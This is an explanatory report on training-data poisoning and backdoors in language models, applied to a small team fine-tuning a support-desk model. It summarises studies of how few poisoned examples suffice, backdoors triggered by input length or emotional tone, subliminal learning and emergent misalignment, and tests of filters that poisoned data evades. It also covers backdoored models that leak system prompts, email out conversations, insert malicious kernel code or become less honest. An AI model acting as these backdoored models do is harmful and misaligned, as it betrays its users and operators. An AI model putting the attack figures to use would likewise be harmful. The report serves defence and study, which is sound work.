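A careful reviewer could catch many of these poisoned examples because their labels are wrong. A clean-label backdoor avoids this by putting the trigger only in examples that already deserve the attacker's label, such as routine tickets marked "routine". This makes the trigger harder to plant, because the model can already get the right answer from the text and has less to learn from the trigger. In the simple model, an outage report falsely marked "routine" has a $P$ of 0.95, so the first push on $w$ is $0.95\eta$. For a truly routine ticket with $c = -3$,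 $P$ is 0.05 and the push is about a twentieth as large. Early clean-label attacks on image classifiers altered the pictures to make their real content harder to recognise, so that the trigger became the easier clue.

### Poison as a percentage and as a count

Researchers used to describe the size of an attack mainly as a percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2024 experiment in which an attacker with 0.1% of the pre-training data could plant several kinds of backdoor. That experiment trained models of every size on the same amount of text, but developers normally train larger models on more. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). An attacker who needed 0.1% would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000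 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

They tested whether an attacker needs that many. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data, and ran each setup three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

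The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A poisoned document was a stretch of ordinary text followed by the phrase and then by random tokens. To measure success, the researchers gave each model 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how improbable a text of $T$ tokens is, given the probability $p_i$ of each token:

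$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p_i\right)$$

Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text had visibly degraded. A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely tokens.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, where the final increase in perplexity was above 200. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. Charts from Anthropic, an AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, show that the smallest model was the hardest to poison with 250 documents. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the larger models. With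 500 documents, the final increase was similar for all four sizes.

The same charts suggest that 100 poisoned documents were only slightly too few. In the runs with 250 and 500, the two largest models began to produce gibberish after reading roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The two smaller models needed about 100 to 250, and that number hardly changed when the researchers halved or doubled the amount of clean text.

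Souly and colleagues then tried a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they started from a partly trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. A model adjusts its parameters once per batch of data, and each poisoned example had less effect when many shared a batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. When they used batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, the model learned the backdoor after four batches, or about 4,100 examples. The figure of 250 therefore does not apply to every behaviour and training schedule.

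### Poison counts in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments in the same study are closer to the invented team's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model the same size as the team's, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They mixed poisoned examples with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean ones and ran each setting five times. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success rate, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and they mostly refused when given a similar but incorrect phrase.

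A formula fitted to these results suggests that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows roughly with $\ln(\ln n)$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset. Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, $\ln(\ln n)$ rises only from 1.93 to 2.44. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit their data about as well, so the results are better evidence that the number hardly grows than that it follows any exact rule.

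The researchers repeated the work on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. The backdoor that switches the model to German succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The harmful-request backdoor took more poisoned examples on this model than on Llama, and the researchers couldn't explain why because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training method.

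The number of poisoned examples needed varied considerably with ordinary training settings. With 1,000 training examples, the attack needed 20 poisoned ones to pass 80% success at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest. A team that picks a high learning rate to finish training sooner therefore also makes the attack easier.

In the Llama runs, Souly and colleagues always included as many harmful requests with refusals as poisoned examples, and enlarged the dataset only with harmless instructions, which had little to do with the behaviour under attack. The experiment doesn't show how much it would help a support desk to add thousands of correctly labelled outage reports, which would be much more similar to the poisoned examples.

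General benchmarks would have been a poor warning of the backdoor, because the poisoned model scored higher on a set of easy science questions than the model fine-tuned on clean data. The original Llama model scored 95%. After fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples it scored 50%, and when 100 of the 1,000 examples were poisoned it scored 75%. Each score rests on only 100 questions. The researchers suggest that the poisoned dataset lowered the score less because it was more varied.

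### The effect of later clean training

A poisoned model is often trained further on clean data. Souly and colleagues tested the effect of this by training Pythia on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its 143,000-batch run, then finishing the run on clean text. The backdoor's success rate declined slowly, and the backdoor still partly worked at the end. The model also became less likely to react to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which made it harder to discover the backdoor by accident.

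In another test, they planted the German backdoor with three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. All three backdoors started with a success rate near 100%, but their rates fell at different speeds over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training. Two backdoors that look equally strong may not last equally long, though the researchers say three cases are too few to explain the difference.

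Fine-tuning gave a more hopeful result. When all the poisoned examples came first, continued training on clean data nearly eliminated the Llama backdoor after 100,000 examples, ten times as many as the invented team has.

Far fewer examples were enough to weaken a backdoor when they directly opposed the attacker's chosen behaviour. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5-turbo models that answered in German when triggered, and trained them on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples weakened the backdoor considerably. It took at least 100 to bring its success rate below 30%, and the rate did not fall to zero. The same treatment brought the Pythia backdoor's success rate almost to zero. But the researchers knew what they were trying to remove, and a team that doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor, or what the backdoor does, can't write examples against it.

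None of these tests reproduced the instruction and safety training that a commercial model receives before release, and Souly and colleagues say they did not establish whether backdoors survive it. The planted behaviours were also simple, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant than gibberish. The company also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training data, rather than producing enough of it, since an attacker who is sure of getting one web page included could make that page longer.

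### Input length as a trigger

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors triggered by the length of the input, which a reviewer who searches the training data for odd words can miss. The attacker in their experiments controls only some of the training data, and must know its format and be able to estimate length in tokens. The poisoned examples are ordinary texts of the chosen length with the attacker's answer in place of the correct one.

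Length can act as a trigger because a language model receives information about each token's position. It processes many tokens at once, so it needs this information to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", but the same information also indicates how long the input is. Wen and colleagues tested this by changing the position numbers inside a model whose backdoor activated at 90 tokens or more. They gave it news stories of 30 to 60 tokens and left the words unchanged. When they doubled the spacing between position numbers, the model gave the attacker's answer on 82% of the stories, and when they tripled it, on all of them. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect. The model was therefore reacting to the distance between tokens, which is normally larger in a longer text.

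With 90 poisoned examples, the attack on a news-sorting task succeeded 91% of the time on average, with a spread of about 8 points either way. The baseline was about 25%, since there were only four categories and clean models already put that share of stories in the attacker's category. The success rate approached 100% when the poison rate reached about 5%. The attack worked on Gemma models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters and on three other model families. It also worked when the researchers trained only a small adapter, as a team with one graphics card would. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger usually fell by less than two points, although it fell by 5.6 points on a broad test of general knowledge.

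Clean data also contains long inputs. Wen and colleagues added correctly labelled examples that meet the trigger condition, and the table shows the attack success rate as the number of these examples increased.

| Length that activates the backdoor | 20 clean examples | 50 clean examples | 100 clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact length | 96.9% | 96.7% | 78.1% |
| A range of lengths | 98.1% | 96.2% | 86.7% |
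| Any length above a minimum | 98.0% | 96.4% | 94.9% |

Clean examples weakened the link, as the simple model predicts, but 100 of them were far from enough to break it. When the trigger was a minimum length, they barely changed the backdoor. The team's 4,000 past tickets would probably include several hundred long ones with correct labels, more than the experiment tried, so the attack might be weaker on a support desk than on these news stories.

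The boundary is also less sharp than an attacker would want. In one version, the model was meant to reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, once the input reached 64 tokens. It did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 55% at 63 and 100% at 67. Ordinary testing with inputs a little below the limit could therefore expose the backdoor. Wen and colleagues also suggest testing for it directly by making the same request at several lengths and looking for an abrupt change in the response.

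A backdoor triggered by the length of a conversation could activate without any help from the attacker, for example when an ordinary customer writes a long complaint. In a simulated chat, the backdoor made the model issue a command to email the conversation to an outside address. In conversations shorter than 500 tokens, this happened once in 100 trials. Between 500 and 700 tokens, the model issued the command with the right contents in 37% of 46 trials. In longer conversations, it did so in 75% of 32 trials. The attack needs a system that carries out the model's commands automatically, and Wen and colleagues call the result a proof of concept rather than a dependable way to steal data.

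The system-prompt backdoor partly survived when the researchers fine-tuned the model on a different task, sorting news stories. The model still revealed the prompt in about 40% of cases, and its accuracy was almost the same as that of a clean model fine-tuned on the same task. A small team that downloads and fine-tunes a poisoned base model may therefore keep part of the backdoor without noticing any loss in performance.

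### Writing style as a trigger

The trigger in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* is an emotional tone rather than a fixed phrase. The researchers used a language model to rewrite a small share of the training inputs in a chosen tone, keeping the requests the same, and paired them with the attacker's answer. The attacker again controlled only the data. To play the victim, the researchers trained adapters on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters using one consumer graphics card, a setup similar to a small team's.

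To find out what the model was reacting to, they added the visible signs of emotion to neutral requests. Capital letters alone activated the backdoor in 3% of cases, repeated punctuation in 6% and emoji in 31%. All three together activated it in 45%, compared with 98% for the full rewrite. When they removed those signs from the emotional requests, the backdoor still activated in 93% of cases, but when they rewrote the requests in a neutral tone, the rate fell to zero. The model had evidently learned to react to tone in general, so a search for particular words or symbols would find only part of the pattern.

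For news stories, a poison rate of 0.5%, or about 400 examples, raised the success rate to at least 99.9% on seven models. The experiments don't show the smallest number that works on this task. On the much smaller question-sorting dataset, 55 examples gave a 100% success rate on all four models tested. Training made four passes over the data, so the models saw each poisoned example four times. Souly and colleagues used one pass, and would probably have needed fewer poisoned examples with four.

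The clean inputs in these experiments were mostly neutral in tone, so very few of them contradicted the link between emotion and the attacker's answer. A support desk, however, gets angry messages every day. If the team's data includes several hundred angry complaints with correct labels, those examples would counteract an anger trigger, just as clean examples containing a common word counteract a trigger based on that word. None of these experiments tested emotional triggers on data that was already emotional. An unusually formal or cheerful tone would be rarer in support tickets, so the results for news stories probably apply better to that kind of trigger.

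### Demonstrations from outside the research literature

Two company demonstrations, neither peer-reviewed, have attracted attention because they were cheap or worked every time. In 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the software-security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model so that it wrote insecure code. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the model did this reliably after ten poisoned training examples, and the work took about an hour and cost under $100. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, on the French site Developpez.com, describes hidden behaviour that activates only under specific conditions.

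Ten examples is the lowest count in any of these reports, but it is hard to interpret because Digital Trends does not give the model, the size of the dataset or the success rate. Ten examples might have been one in a thousand or most of the training data. Paxton-Fear also appears to have run the fine-tuning herself, which would have let her choose the learning rate and the number of passes. Digital Trends reports that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones, and Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study that reached the same conclusion.

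Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that the published weights of a downloaded model are much harder to inspect than ordinary software and that nobody has tools to detect tampering reliably. Semgrep has a commercial interest in the subject, and Paxton-Fear's demonstration supports the narrower point that altering a model before uploading it takes few resources.

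*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a blog post by the security company AISLE, describes a similar experiment on five open-weight models. The writer trained one adapter for each model. When asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the models inserted malicious code every time. They behaved normally on every other task the writer tried. The trigger was the subject of the request, so any developer using one of these models to work on the kernel would activate it by accident.

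An attacker who runs the training doesn't need to worry about how many examples other people will add, and can keep adjusting the settings until the backdoor works. AISLE's 100% result therefore shows what an altered download could contain, but not what a contractor could do by slipping examples into the team's dataset.

### What the counts mean for 10,000 examples

The fine-tuning experiments suggest roughly how many examples an attacker would need to place in the team's dataset. The third column gives each count as a share of 10,000.

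| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Share of 10,000 | Attacker controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, switch to German | 50–90 | 0.5–0.9% | Some of the data | Success above 80% |
| *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, sorting questions | 55 | 0.55% | Some of the data | 100% on four models |
| Wen and colleagues, input length | 90 | 0.9% | Some of the data | 91% on average |
| *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, instructions | 364 | 3.6% | Some of the data | 99% or more |
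| Paxton-Fear, insecure code | 10 | 0.1% | Apparently the whole training run | "Reliable", with no rate given |

For a small dataset, thinking in counts is partly reassuring. The older figure of 0.1% would have meant ten poisoned examples out of 10,000, but most of these experiments used at least five times as many, so an attacker with access to only a handful of tickets would probably fail. Collecting more clean data may not make the team safer, however. If the team added 90,000 clean tickets, 90 poisoned ones would fall from 0.9% of the data to 0.09%, but the results from Souly and colleagues suggest that the backdoor would work about as well.

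The number of examples one outsider can supply is therefore a better guide to the risk than the overall poison rate. Ninety examples are 4.5% of the contractors' work and 9% of the user feedback, and one labeller could produce that many in a normal week.

So few poisoned tickets are also easy to mistake for honest labelling errors. If the team read 300 tickets at random, it would have about a 94% chance of drawing at least one of the 90 poisoned ones, and would draw about three on average. But if honest errors were as common as in the RVL-CDIP office documents, the sample would also contain about 30 of those. A reviewer reading tickets one at a time would probably correct all 33 labels and assume they were careless mistakes, leaving the other 87 poisoned tickets in the training set.

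## Experiments in which each training example looks harmless

A reviewer who reads a mislabelled outage report can usually spot the error. Since 2025, researchers have also changed how models behave by using training examples that contain no visible mistake, or only an oddity that few readers would connect with the change.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that one language model can pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment. The researchers give one model, the teacher, a system prompt that describes a love of cats. They ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists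 without the cat prompt. They ask the student to name its favourite animal and check whether it answers "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for only four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Nief and colleagues found it for more animals, using 10,000 number lists per dataset. In one setup, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. They also found the effect in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

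*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a version of the experiment that uses handwritten digits instead of language. The teacher network learns to recognise digits but also has extra outputs that are not trained. The student learns to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. Its training data contains no digits or labels, yet it gains some ability to recognise digits.

### Why a shared base model matters

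In these experiments, the teacher and student start from the same parameters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation that, under suitable conditions, copying such a teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

A simplified case with one output shows why. Suppose a small change $\Delta$ to the teacher's parameters produces the preference for cats. Let $g$ list how strongly each parameter affects one number in the teacher's reply. The change shifts that number by $g \cdot \Delta$, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A student that trains on the shifted number changes its own parameters by $\eta\,(g \cdot \Delta)\,g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

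$$\eta\,(g \cdot \Delta)\,g \cdot \Delta = \eta\,(g \cdot \Delta)^2$$

A square can't be negative, so this step never takes the student in the opposite direction from the teacher. A student with different starting parameters has a different $g$, so the overlap could be negative.

Experiments on the models' internal activity support the idea of a shared direction. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers removed a single direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the training data, and nearly all the effect disappeared. Adding that direction to a model with no special prompt was enough to produce the effect.

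Transfer may not require a shared base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer between models that differed in starting parameters, training text, size or architecture, though sometimes in only one direction. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when both models derive from the same base model.

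### What this means for machine-written tickets

The invented team runs less risk if it gets practice tickets from a model unrelated to its own than from a related one. But it may seem natural to have last year's fine-tuned model write examples for this year's, or to download another version of the same base model to do it. If the model that writes the tickets has an unwanted trait, the team may not notice it by reading them.

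Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. It depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they updated every parameter. It also depended on the system prompt. The student that answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in its training did so only 12.9% of the time without it. A support desk would normally use the same system prompt in training and in service, so this last result offers it little reassurance.

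The claim that adapters cause the effect also looks too strong. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) updated every parameter of a Gemma model in nine runs. The model picked up the trait in all nine, though it later lost it in six. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also found that the effect doesn't require adapters, although small teams often use them anyway.

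### Emergent misalignment

Training data on one narrow subject can also change how a model behaves on others. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A reviewer who knows about security could object to the code, but would have no obvious reason to expect harmful answers on other subjects.

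The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open-weight models, training each on secure and on insecure code. Only two models were consistently more misaligned after the insecure code, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. None of the models with 8 billion parameters, the size the invented team uses, showed the effect. The effect tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier avoided any detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

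Domingues and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, and measured how far each one moved toward always misbehaving. If $r$ is the rate of misaligned answers before fine-tuning and $r'$ is the rate afterwards, the score is

$$\frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 20% to 40%, for example, scores 0.25. The researchers averaged this score over eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data.

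| Model | Average score over the 13 datasets |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

These scores show no clear link with model size, and the two newest models have the lowest scores. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may be weak evidence of its resistance, because the adapters did not modify part of its unusual architecture. Each score also comes from only one training run per dataset, and part of Ministral's score may reflect a general loss of ability.

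Many of the 13 datasets contain obviously bad answers, such as incorrect financial advice, which a reviewer could find. Training on insecure code had much less effect. Averaged over the eight models, it produced no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, although it increased discrimination on the broader test. A small team is probably more likely to have trouble from confidently wrong replies to customers than from code with hidden flaws.

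### Archaic bird names

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. Even an expert would find little to object to in these examples. After the fine-tuning, the model answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century.

The examples could teach the model either to use old bird names or to write like somebody from that period. GPT-4.1 generalised in the second way. Clarke and colleagues note that the original researchers found a much weaker effect in one open-weight model and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B. They also found no significant effect when they trained Qwen3-8B on the archaic names alone, but they did find one when they added modern names.

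### Homeopathic learning

Clarke and colleagues found that harmless data can make a poisoned dataset work. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that dilution strengthens a remedy.

In the main experiment, the teacher was Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German. It wrote number lists in response to requests from a user called Michael. The researchers kept only correctly formatted lists, so the training data contained no German words. Qwen3-8B without that instruction wrote the clean lists, for users with other names or no name. After training, the researchers asked each student ten everyday questions, such as how it was today, with and without the name Michael.

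| Training data | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| The same 5,000, trained for as many steps as the mixture below | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | At most 4.0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72.0% |
| 10,000 poisoned lists and 20,000 general instructions | 0% |

The student trained on the mixture never answered in German when the question came from somebody else. The effect required the name, and when the researchers removed names from all the examples, the rate fell to zero in all nine settings they tried. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data, because general instructions had no effect without clean number lists.

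The effect appeared only above a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 gave 18.0% German answers and 1,500 gave 70.0%. In a training set of 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 58.7%, when 30% of the lists were poisoned. A second set of runs with the same proportion of poisoned lists gave only 36.7%, so the exact figures are uncertain.

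The researchers found the same pattern in a digit classifier. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, added a small white patch to each and labelled them all "7". The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The trained classifier labelled 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7". When the researchers added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data, that rate rose to 60.5%. When they instead added 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, it fell from 9.8% to 6.2%. A reviewer would notice the wrong labels, but the experiment shows that the effect doesn't require a language model or a teacher.

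The bird names gave a similar result. After training on 600 archaic names, all given to Michael, Qwen3-8B answered him in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. When the training data also included 20,000 examples that gave other users names still in use, the rate was 71.9%. However, the language model that judged the answers tended to accept too many. When a person checked 220 answers it had accepted in related runs, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona.

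A smaller experiment tested harmful behaviour. In the poisoned examples, the system prompt asked the model to exploit a scoring rule, and the answer did so instead of doing the task properly. After training on only these examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt. When four-fifths of the 970 training examples were clean, the rate under the same prompt was 15.7%, but under an ordinary prompt it stayed close to the untrained model's rate.

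All these results come from one research group, which tested two small language models and one image classifier. The group reports that it reproduced the results by giving Claude, Anthropic's language model, descriptions of the experiments and their results. This is weaker evidence than a replication by another group.

### A regression explanation

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression that has two inputs, the task and the trigger. In the table, 1 means an input is present, and the trait measures how far the student should lean toward German.

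| Input | Task: number list | Trigger: "Michael" | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned example | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean example | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyday question from Michael | 0 | 1 | To be predicted |

The regression gives the task a weight $b_1$ and the trigger a weight $b_2$, and predicts the trait by adding the weights of the inputs that are present. With only poisoned examples, any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits perfectly. A penalty on changing the original model favours the pair that requires the smallest change. A whole request for numbers affects the model's internal activity much more than a single name does, so linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change than linking it to the trigger. An everyday question contains no request for numbers, so the model produces no German.

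Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which pushes $b_1$ toward zero. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the regression minimises

$$n_p(1 - b_1 - b_2)^2 + n_c\,b_1^2 + a\,b_1^2 + c\,b_2^2$$

The first two terms measure the errors on the poisoned and clean examples, and the last two are the penalties. The solution for the trigger's weight is

$$b_2 = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)}$$

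Clarke and colleagues use $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned lists, those values give:

| Clean lists | Task weight $b_1$ | Trigger weight $b_2$ | Sum: number request from Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The trigger weight is the predicted strength of the trait on an everyday question from Michael, not the percentage of answers in German. Training on the clean data doesn't reduce $b_1$ if that data has nothing in common with the number task, so the trigger weight stays at 0.03.

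Measurements inside two students fit this account. The student trained only on poisoned lists shifted slightly toward German on every kind of prompt, but not enough to change its answers. The student trained on the mixture shifted about six times as far as the first when the prompt contained "Michael", and hardly at all otherwise. But the regression can't explain why 50,000 or more poisoned lists were enough to teach Gemma the backdoor without any clean data.

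### Why clean data barely mattered in earlier experiments

Souly and colleagues found that clean data barely changed an attack's success rate. The last column of the table suggests how both findings can be true. Souly and colleagues ran their fine-tuning tests on the same kind of request as the poisoned examples, so the task and the trigger were both present. In that case, the regression predicts a strong effect with or without clean data. Clarke and colleagues mostly tested on other kinds of input, where only the trigger's weight contributes to the prediction.

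Their digit classifier labelled patched images of 0 to 4 as "7" almost every time, whether or not the training data included clean versions. The clean images did affect its labels for the digits that had never appeared with the patch.

The amount of contrast may also matter. In the table, increasing the number of clean lists from 5,000 to 100,000 adds little to the trigger weight. The Llama experiments by Souly and colleagues always included refused harmful requests without the trigger, so the models had relevant clean examples from the start. This reconciliation is inferred from the regression, and testing it directly would require measuring both kinds of input in the same model.

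Clean data can also weaken an effect. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier subliminal-learning experiment in which the transfer nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. The result probably differed because nothing in the prompts distinguished the two teachers' lists.

Testing a contractor's 2,000 examples by training a trial model on them alone could therefore give the team a false result, because the examples might have a different effect once mixed with the other 8,000. The contractor's template or a tag naming the source could act as an accidental trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such features before mixing data, but they haven't tested whether this works.

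### Predicting side effects by reading the data

Reading a whole dataset doesn't solve the problem either. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to build 6,575 small datasets that each changed a model's behaviour in one of eight chosen ways. One consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model fine-tuned on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

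In a test with 64 of these datasets, 21 machine-learning researchers were given eight behaviours and tried to choose one that the dataset in question would cause. They were right 63% of the time. Random guesses would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. A frontier language model scored 86%, partly because it often chose one especially common side effect. It chose the behaviour the search had aimed for in 57% of cases, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% by chance.

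The search used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets also had their intended effect on all five other models tested, including Qwen3-8B. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers retrained on the same data. Each dataset had about 150 examples and made up the model's entire fine-tuning data, so the results don't show what 150 such examples would do among the team's 10,000.

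### How likely a small team is to meet these effects

Accidental side effects also occur in real products. Ye and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills and later found that the data had made the model less honest. A three-person team could miss a similar change, because it would probably test its model only on tickets. A change in tone or a tendency to agree with customers seems more likely than the extreme answers seen in GPT-4o, because emergent misalignment from insecure code is weak in small models.

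Accidental subliminal transfer requires the model that generates the training examples to have an unwanted trait and, in most cases, to share a base model with the model being trained. The team can largely avoid that combination by checking which base model its machine-written examples came from. Broad shifts caused by ordinary-looking human data are harder to rule out.

This kind of deliberate attack is possible but difficult. In one series of experiments with the bird names, as few as 100 poisoned examples among 5,000 were enough. But the attacker would also need the rest of the data to provide the right contrast, and an attacker using number lists would usually need to know the team's base model. An ordinary backdoor can work with about as few examples and gives the attacker direct control over the model's answer. An attacker would have little reason to choose the harder method unless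 they expected somebody to read the training data closely.

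## Tests of methods that look for poison in the data

Few teams can read 10,000 training examples closely, so researchers have built data filters, programs that score every example and flag or remove suspicious ones. Confident learning is a filter for wrong labels. A poison filter may also have to catch poisoned examples with correct labels, so its designers have to guess what else distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones.

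### What a filter's error rates mean for 10,000 examples

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples it flags. Suppose 50 of the invented team's 10,000 examples are poisoned, and the team runs a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 poisoned examples | 45 | 5 |
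| 9,950 clean examples | about 498 | about 9,452 |

The filter flags about 543 examples, and only one in twelve is poisoned. There are 199 clean examples for every poisoned one, so even though both error rates seem low, the filter wrongly flags more clean examples than there are poisoned ones in the data.

At 30 seconds each, one person could read 543 tickets in about four and a half hours. The same filter run over a billion web documents would produce about 50 million false alarms, which would take one person roughly 200 years to read full-time. A filter that produces too many false alarms to check by hand at web scale can therefore still be useful to three people with a small dataset.

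The team could also delete everything the filter flags and lose 5% of its clean data. Unusual clean examples tend to get high scores too, so this could do more harm than losing a random 5%. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, warn that a filter may remove more from some data sources than from others, changing the mix of what remains. A support desk could lose most of its few tickets about legal threats this way.

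### Unusual text and high loss

The simplest filters rely on bad training data looking badly made. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Anti-AI in the Wild* using Poison Fountain, a service that feeds faulty text and code to programs collecting web pages for AI training. Three researchers read 164 of its code samples and found defects such as broken logic in 66.5% of them. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public filtering pipeline designed for a code-writing model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The pipeline checks the form of the code but not whether it is correct.

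Other filters look for text with high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it low probability. A rare trigger word in a normal sentence should raise the perplexity. ONION, a 2021 defence, deletes words that do this. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ONION on four question-answering datasets. When the trigger was a writing style, the attack still succeeded 93% to 99% of the time. When the triggers were rare inserted words, the attack's success rate ranged from 6% to 96% depending on the dataset. ONION also deleted useful words, and accuracy on clean questions fell by 8 to 25 points.

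Perplexity did even worse in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026). They built poisoned datasets that raise a model's score on a benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use them. The triggers were a topic or the formatting of the answer options, so the text contained no odd words. The test used equal numbers of poisoned and clean inputs and allowed a false positive rate of up to 5%.

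| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% |
| Harmless requests that sound risky | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% |

Flagging 5% of the examples at random would have caught about 5% of the poison. The filter did worse because the poisoned text was more ordinary than the clean text.

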